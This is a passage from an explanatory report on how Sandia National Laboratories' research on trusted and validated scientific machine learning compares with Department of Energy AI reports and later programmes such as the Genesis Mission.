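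Oldfield told the workshop that its outcomes would "likely influence future NNSA investments." He also said that the weapons program could not do the work alone, since it already relied on billions of dollars of industry investment, but that it would need to adapt industry's technology for it to work well.

### What would count as assurance

The fullest account of assurance is in Chapter 4, on the control of complex engineered systems. It is the first of that chapter's six grand challenges and has five parts:

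- **Uncertainty quantification:** rigorous bounds on error, so that users know when to trust a prediction.
- **Validation:** a continuous process that keeps up with changes in the physical system.
- **Robustness:** stable behavior when data are noisy, conditions shift or somebody attacks the system.
- **Explainability and causal analysis:** a link from each decision to a meaningful pattern in the data, and then to a cause.
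- **Anomaly detection:** recognition of conditions that the designers did not treat as normal.

The chapter also repeats the 2020 report's test of whether an AI model makes the right decision for the right reason. The test may have come through David Womble, who probably helped to lead the 2020 chapter on assurance, opened the 2022 workshop on control systems and was a key contributor to the new report.

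The requirement for continuous validation is an advance on the 2020 report. A power grid gains solar panels and batteries, and a weapon component ages, so evidence that a model was adequate five years ago may no longer apply. Causal analysis is harder to carry out because, according to Carter and colleagues, it requires experiments on the physical system, and no grid operator will cause a citywide blackout to test a hypothesis. Their proposed grid pilot would start with a model that only gives advice and gradually give it control. That limits the harm from an error and provides time to collect evidence, though mostly about normal operating conditions.

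Chapter 12, on mathematics, calls for methods that check every step in building a model, so that engineers can trace a bad result to the data, the training algorithm or the type of model. It also calls for "certifiable performance bounds," tests of whether a dataset is large enough for its purpose, and a defined range of conditions in which a model works. According to the chapter, certificates without sound mathematics would create false confidence, which is worse than having no certificates. This is the strongest statement on assurance in either report, and it fits weapons work better than the 2020 argument that people would not adopt models they didn't trust.

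The chapter also raises the problem of certifying a system built from separately certified models, and gives the nuclear stockpile as an example. If 50 models each give an acceptable answer 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all 50 will be acceptable only about 60% of the time. Real errors may be correlated, which can raise or lower that figure, so certifying each model separately is not enough to certify the system.

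The requirement that an AI system provide "suitable evidence, as judged by the decision-maker" needs more care, because a decision-maker can find a bad explanation persuasive. The chapter calls for research on trust in cognitive science, but an independent standard of proof is still needed.

Neither chapter sets an acceptable error rate, but both give timetables. Chapter 4 puts the foundations of assurance in the first three years, pilot-scale control in years three to five, and control of regional or national infrastructure in years five to ten. Chapter 12 puts a theory of how models behave outside their training data in years three to five, so the first pilots could begin before the theory meant to justify them is ready.

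### Ethics

Chapter 16 is mostly about recruiting and training a workforce and covers ethics only briefly. Participants in department roundtables in late 2021 and early 2022 had asked for an advisory framework on ethical questions, and Carter and colleagues say the spread of language models made the need more urgent. They want principles specific to the department that balance discovery against effects on society "while not compromising national security," with practical guidance for applying them.

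The report's ethics passages leave the principles to a future framework and do not discuss what AI should or should not do in nuclear weapons work. Chapter 10 proposes AI for designing, building and monitoring weapons but does not discuss decisions to use them.

### Where Sandia appears in the text

The report does not record who wrote each chapter. The list of key contributors is arranged by laboratory, and Chapters 4, 10 and 12 carry no bylines. A footnote in Chapter 10 names Sandia as one of the three laboratories in the machine learning initiative, but otherwise Sandia's work appears without the laboratory's name. In a list of experimental facilities, Carter and colleagues name Livermore as the home of the National Ignition Facility but do not say that the Z machine, which produces extreme pressures and temperatures, is Sandia's. The report also mentions the trusted plant for radiation-hardened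 chips and the simulation codes Aleph and Aria without identifying them as Sandia's.

The report also cites work by Sandia researchers. Chapter 10 cites a 2021 paper by Rajamanickam and others on using neural networks to speed up calculations of material properties. Chapter 12 cites a 2020 report by Ann Speed and David Stracuzzi on trusted analytics in national security to support its call for research on trust.

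The closest match to Chapter 10 is the set of slides for Oldfield's talk, which he gave nine months before the report's date. The slides divide NNSA's work into the same four stages as the chapter, with many of the same examples in nearly the same words. Under deployment, the slides list digital twins with aging effects, analysis of embedded sensors and "predicting problems before they occur," while the chapter has "awareness of potential problems before they occur." The slides also describe a Sandia project to classify aging devices, a problem the chapter discusses at length.

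A Sandia manager was therefore presenting the chapter's framework before the report came out, but this doesn't show that Sandia devised it. Oldfield was speaking for NNSA, and Chapter 10 credits earlier planning meetings in the simulation program and a forthcoming strategy for AI in nuclear deterrence. That strategy appears to be Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues' *AI National Defense Strategy* (2024). Its contributors include nine people from Sandia (among them Feddema, Oldfield, Rajamanickam and Ray), nine from Los Alamos and six from Livermore. The three laboratories probably developed the framework together.

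## Sandia's own work on AI assurance, compared with the reports

Twelve years before the first AI town hall, Sandia published *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007), in which Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano proposed scoring how carefully engineers had checked a physics simulation before relying on it. The three were arguing partly against two views they had heard: that the simulation with the most detailed physics must predict best, and that a sufficiently good scientist's results can be trusted without further checks.

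### Scoring a simulation

Assessors give a score from 0 to 3 for each of six elements: the geometry, the physics and material models, code verification, solution verification (estimating the numerical error in a particular result), model validation, and uncertainty quantification. Requirements accumulate from one level to the next, and partial progress earns a fraction, such as 1.5. For model validation, the levels are roughly these:

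| Level | Evidence | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judgment, with few or no comparisons with measurements | Early scoping studies |
| 1 | Measured accuracy, but for outputs not directly relevant to the application | Design support |
| 2 | Measured accuracy for some key outputs, with some peer review | Support for qualifying a high-consequence system |
| 3 | Measured accuracy for all important outputs in directly relevant conditions, with independent review | Certification based mainly on simulation |

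In one worked example, the six scores are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The last zero means that nobody has studied the uncertainties. If engineers then run the simulation several times and find that variation in weld strength has a large effect, the last score rises to 1, although the predictions are no more accurate. The decision-maker now knows one more reason why the predictions might be wrong. Oberkampf and colleagues stress this distinction because users kept mistaking higher scores for better accuracy.

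They also advise against combining scores. If managers insist, the summary should show the minimum and maximum beside the average. In the original example the average is 0.83, which would hide both zeros on its own. The method has no pass mark, but Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, describe how a program can set target levels for its intended application and direct money to the elements that fall short. The method's rules on peer review are unclear at level 2, where the 2007 summary requires some external review but the fuller description accepts an internal group.

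Hills, Witkowski and colleagues write in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model* that Sandia has used the tool mainly for simulations that support nuclear weapons work. It doesn't transfer easily to machine learning. A purely data-driven network would score 0 for physics, the level for models whose form is "unknown or fully empirical." Code verification is also awkward, because most neural networks have no known rate of error reduction to test against. With a conventional second-order method, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to a quarter, say from 8% to 2%, so engineers suspect a bug if it falls only to 4%.

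### The workshop before the town halls

In January 2018 the department's applied mathematicians held a workshop on "scientific machine learning." It led to a 2019 Department of Energy report, which the 2020 report cites. Habib Najm of Sandia was one of ten organizers and session leaders under a chair from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The ten also included one person each from Livermore and Los Alamos. Two more Sandia researchers contributed, including Laura Swiler, who had written about the maturity model with Knupp.

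The report has three foundational themes. Domain awareness means building existing scientific knowledge into a model. Developers can impose a physical law as a hard constraint, which the model cannot break, or as a soft one, by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = error on the data + λ × violation of the law

If λ is small, the model may violate the physical law to fit the data slightly better. Sandia used a third approach in a project that Oldfield described to the 2022 workshop. Engineers kept a conventional model of how a material deforms and trained a network only on the difference between that model's predictions and the measurements. The network then needs less data because the conventional model already accounts for most of the behavior.

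Interpretability means that people can understand how a model reaches its results. The 2019 report includes a Livermore example about a climate model with 21 adjustable parameters. A standard regression over the whole range showed no relationship between two of them and the heat radiated to space. The researchers then mapped the data by region and found two regions where the parameters had strong but opposite effects that canceled out in the average.

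A result is robust if it does not depend on small changes in the training data, the choice of model or computational errors. The 2019 report describes protocols for verification and validation in machine learning as still "in their infancy." It calls for robustness so that scientists will accept these methods, including in "high-regret applications," where mistakes have serious consequences.

The 2020 report's chapter on AI foundations follows this scheme closely. Its first grand challenge is domain knowledge, and its assurance challenge combines interpretability with robustness. It gives the same reason for wanting assurance, which is that people will not adopt the models without it. Stefan Wild and Prabhat, two of the three researchers who probably led the chapter, had contributed to the 2019 report. So the 2018 workshop is a more likely source for the chapter than any Sandia document,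 although Sandia was also involved in the workshop.

### Trusted AI at Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories announced in undated slides that it was "starting a new initiative" because high-consequence national security uses needed research on trusted AI. Feddema's timeline for the Trusted AI initiative begins with fiscal year 2020, which started three weeks before the last town hall. The initiative therefore developed at about the same time as the 2020 report, and the town halls could not have drawn on it as an established program.

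In fiscal year 2020, Sandia's discretionary research fund supported 80 projects with a significant AI focus, about a fifth of all the projects it funded. In fiscal year 2021 it supported 126, or 28%.

Feddema justified the work by arguing that Sandia's problems differ from industry's. Data are few and incomplete, models have to extrapolate beyond them, and adversaries interfere. In military target recognition, an enemy may save its distinctive tactics for wartime, so they never appear in the training data. One of his questions was how to "move beyond 'throw more data and compute' at the problem." Eighteen months later he was listed on the cover of a report whose main argument was for scale. Committee members need not agree with everything in a report, but that argument does not seem to reflect Sandia's agenda.

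In one of the initiative's projects, Mohammad Khalil's team worked on transfer learning, in which a model trained on one problem helps with another that has little data. The team wanted rules for deciding when to transfer knowledge and how much. In another, Gary Saavedra's project looked for tampering in a continuous stream of data, where a series of inputs gives more evidence of an attack than a single input.

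David Stracuzzi's project combined a model's uncertainty with the cost of errors. In an invented example, missing a faulty part costs 1,000 times as much as inspecting it. An engineer should then inspect any part with more than a 0.1% chance of being faulty, even if the model's best guess is that the part is sound.

### Trust is not the goal

Sandia's most original contribution was about the people who use the models. Stracuzzi and Speed (2020), in *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings*, define trustworthiness as a property of a model and trust as something to measure in its user. They reject the common belief that people ignore models because they don't trust them, and that greater accuracy or clearer explanations will produce trust and beneficial use. People can trust a bad model, or trust a good one too much. A highly reliable system can make its users complacent,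 so they miss the rare error and cannot take over when it happens.

Their example is a doctor reading a coronavirus test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the test detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If 1% of patients like this one are infected, a positive result means about a 15% chance of infection. If the symptoms had already raised the chance to 30%, the same result would mean about an 89% chance. How much the doctor should trust the test therefore depends on what else the doctor knows. A doctor who departs from the ideal answer may have trusted the test too much, misread the symptoms or reasoned badly, and an observer usually can't tell which. In security work, the true answer may never be known.

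This argument undercuts the 2020 report's concern with adoption and is closer to the 2023 report's warning about false confidence. The 2023 report cites the longer study by Speed and Stracuzzi, and that citation is the clearest documented link between Sandia's assurance research and either report.

### Three demands compared

| Demand | Earlier or parallel Sandia text | 2020 report | 2023 report |
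|---|---|---|---|
| Validation for a stated use | Accuracy measured in conditions relevant to the application (2007) | A model "appropriate for its intended use" | Evidence that satisfies the decision-maker, updated as the system changes |
| Confidence with little data | Methods for sparse data and extrapolation (2021) | Techniques suited to different sampling situations | Simulated failures, and foundation models adapted with few examples |
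| Resistance to tampering | Detection of attacks in streams of data (2021) | Detection of tainted data; training on misleading inputs | Stability under attack; audits of how developers trained a model |

Only the 2007 text in the Sandia column predates the 2020 report. It called for validation for an intended application, which was a standard principle among people who build simulations, at Sandia and elsewhere. Oberkampf and colleagues reviewed earlier schemes from NASA, the Defense Department and software engineers, and drew on risk studies of reactors and nuclear waste.

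The timing fits better for the 2023 report, since participants at the Bowie State workshop heard about Sandia's approach to assurance directly. Oldfield showed them almost the same table of mission needs that Feddema had presented nine months earlier. He also described a project to judge the credibility of machine learning by adapting the 2007 maturity model. The project's test case was a classifier that predicts the health of aging devices from electrical signals. Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the team would separate random variation from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, and focus its sampling on the uncertainty that more data could reduce.

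But they would have heard similar things from the other weapons laboratories. The joint machine learning strategy that Oldfield summarized for the weapons program already called for physics-constrained models, learning from sparse data, and "validated and explainable machine learning." The project that Carter and colleagues highlight in their NNSA chapter comes from Los Alamos. Its researchers trained several neural networks to predict the forces between atoms in aging materials, and the system tested its own predictions to decide which computationally demanding simulations to run next. This method manages uncertainty with limited data, and it does not obviously draw on Sandia's work.

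Sandia's Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, attributes the emphasis on trusted AI to the NNSA laboratories as a group. Outside that group, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* warns that current evaluation methods can mislead scientists, and calls for finding as many ways a model can fail as possible. The three demands in the table are therefore poor evidence of Sandia's influence. Graded evidence for each use and the separation of trust from trustworthiness are more distinctive, but neither report turns graded evidence into a scoring system for AI.

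### Verification and validation in 2025

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) makes 16 recommendations for building and checking models of physical systems. John Jakeman works at Sandia, and his three co-authors are at universities. They trace their field to department workshops and initiatives that began in 2018, and base their approach on the 2007 maturity model, treating trust as a matter of degree.

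The running example is a network that helps predict how much ice the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland will lose. Developers first train it on simulations, so that it can calculate the glacier's speed from the thickness of the ice and the friction beneath it. Nobody can measure that friction directly, so they calibrate the model by finding the friction that best reproduces the observed surface speeds. This changes the network's inputs but not its trained weights. They then validate the result against separate observations of how fast the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, has moved. They predict the glacier's mass in 2100 only after this validation.

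At each stage the question gets harder and the data get scarcer, and there are no data for 2100. Jakeman and colleagues therefore ask developers to write down the conditions for each stage before they start. In the earlier power supply example, doing this would have exposed the gap between the tests and the intended use, but not the softening insulator.

Developers usually verify a trained model by testing it on held-out data. Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient because it doesn't show how the error changes with more data or a larger model. They recommend training the model repeatedly with different data samples and random starting points, and reporting how much the error varies. Another check is to generate artificial data from a network with known settings and see whether training recovers that network's predictions. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the training or the code,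 because a correct answer is known to exist.

For predictions beyond the validation data, they want developers to add up every source of uncertainty, including two that conventional simulations lack: errors from a finite training sample and from training that settles on a poor solution. They admit that the hardest part, estimating extrapolation errors, remains unsolved. Researchers have made progress for models that combine reliable physics with a less reliable component, but purely learned models still need "significant research." The 2023 report expressed hope for a theory of extrapolation within three to five years.

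Jakeman and colleagues do not set a universal threshold either. They say the model's users must decide what accuracy is acceptable, and they suggest that predicting sea level to within 1% might be enough for one purpose, while an aircraft design needs much greater accuracy. This is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest decision in weapons work to the program that wants to use the model. The paper is a proposal for discussion, so it includes no trial showing that models built this way fail less often.

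Sandia has also done recent work on language models. In February 2025 it applied for a patent on using knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, to give a language model trusted information and check its answers automatically. Sandia also reports a joint exercise with Livermore and the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, in which staff probed a language model for biological risks. Engineers can already check answers against stored facts, but this is a much narrower task than validating a prediction about an untested component.

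### FASST and the Genesis Mission

In 2024 the department proposed a large AI program called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. Sandia's part in the proposal is unclear, and there is no documented evidence that FASST's planners used either report. *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy* (Das, 2024) divides the department's uses of AI into science, energy and climate, and national security. These categories are close to the title of the 2023 report, but they are also the department's missions, so the similarity is not enough to show a link.

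Sandia's role in the Genesis Mission, which the department launched in late 2025, is much better documented. Sandia Lab News' *DOE launches Genesis Mission to transform American science and innovation* (2025) describes Sandia's contribution as AI for stockpile surveillance, manufacturing and monitoring the power grid. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) announced on July 22 that the department had chosen it to lead six projects and join 17 others. One of the collaborations uses AI to speed up the design and licensing of nuclear power plants, and an outside regulator will have to accept the evidence.

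Two people working on Genesis also have ties to the earlier work. Siva Rajamanickam, a key contributor to the 2023 report, is now national co-lead for the infrastructure of the Genesis computing platform, which serves all 17 of the department's laboratories, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Siva Rajamanickam PhD*. Sandia's program manager for Genesis, Jen Gaudioso, directs the computing research center where Feddema and Oldfield worked on the laboratory's earlier AI plans.

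The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) lists autonomous laboratories, materials designed to order and advanced manufacturing, which the 2023 report had also covered. As with FASST, however, no documented citation connects the Genesis Mission to either report, and by 2026 anyone planning AI for the department's laboratories would probably have chosen those subjects.

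Agent Bayes, one of Sandia's Genesis projects, returns to the uncertainty methods that Najm and others promoted in 2019. It is meant to help scientists with Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities as evidence arrives. In September, *Inside the Genesis Mission's first cohort* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported that the project faced a nine-month test of whether AI can do this usefully.
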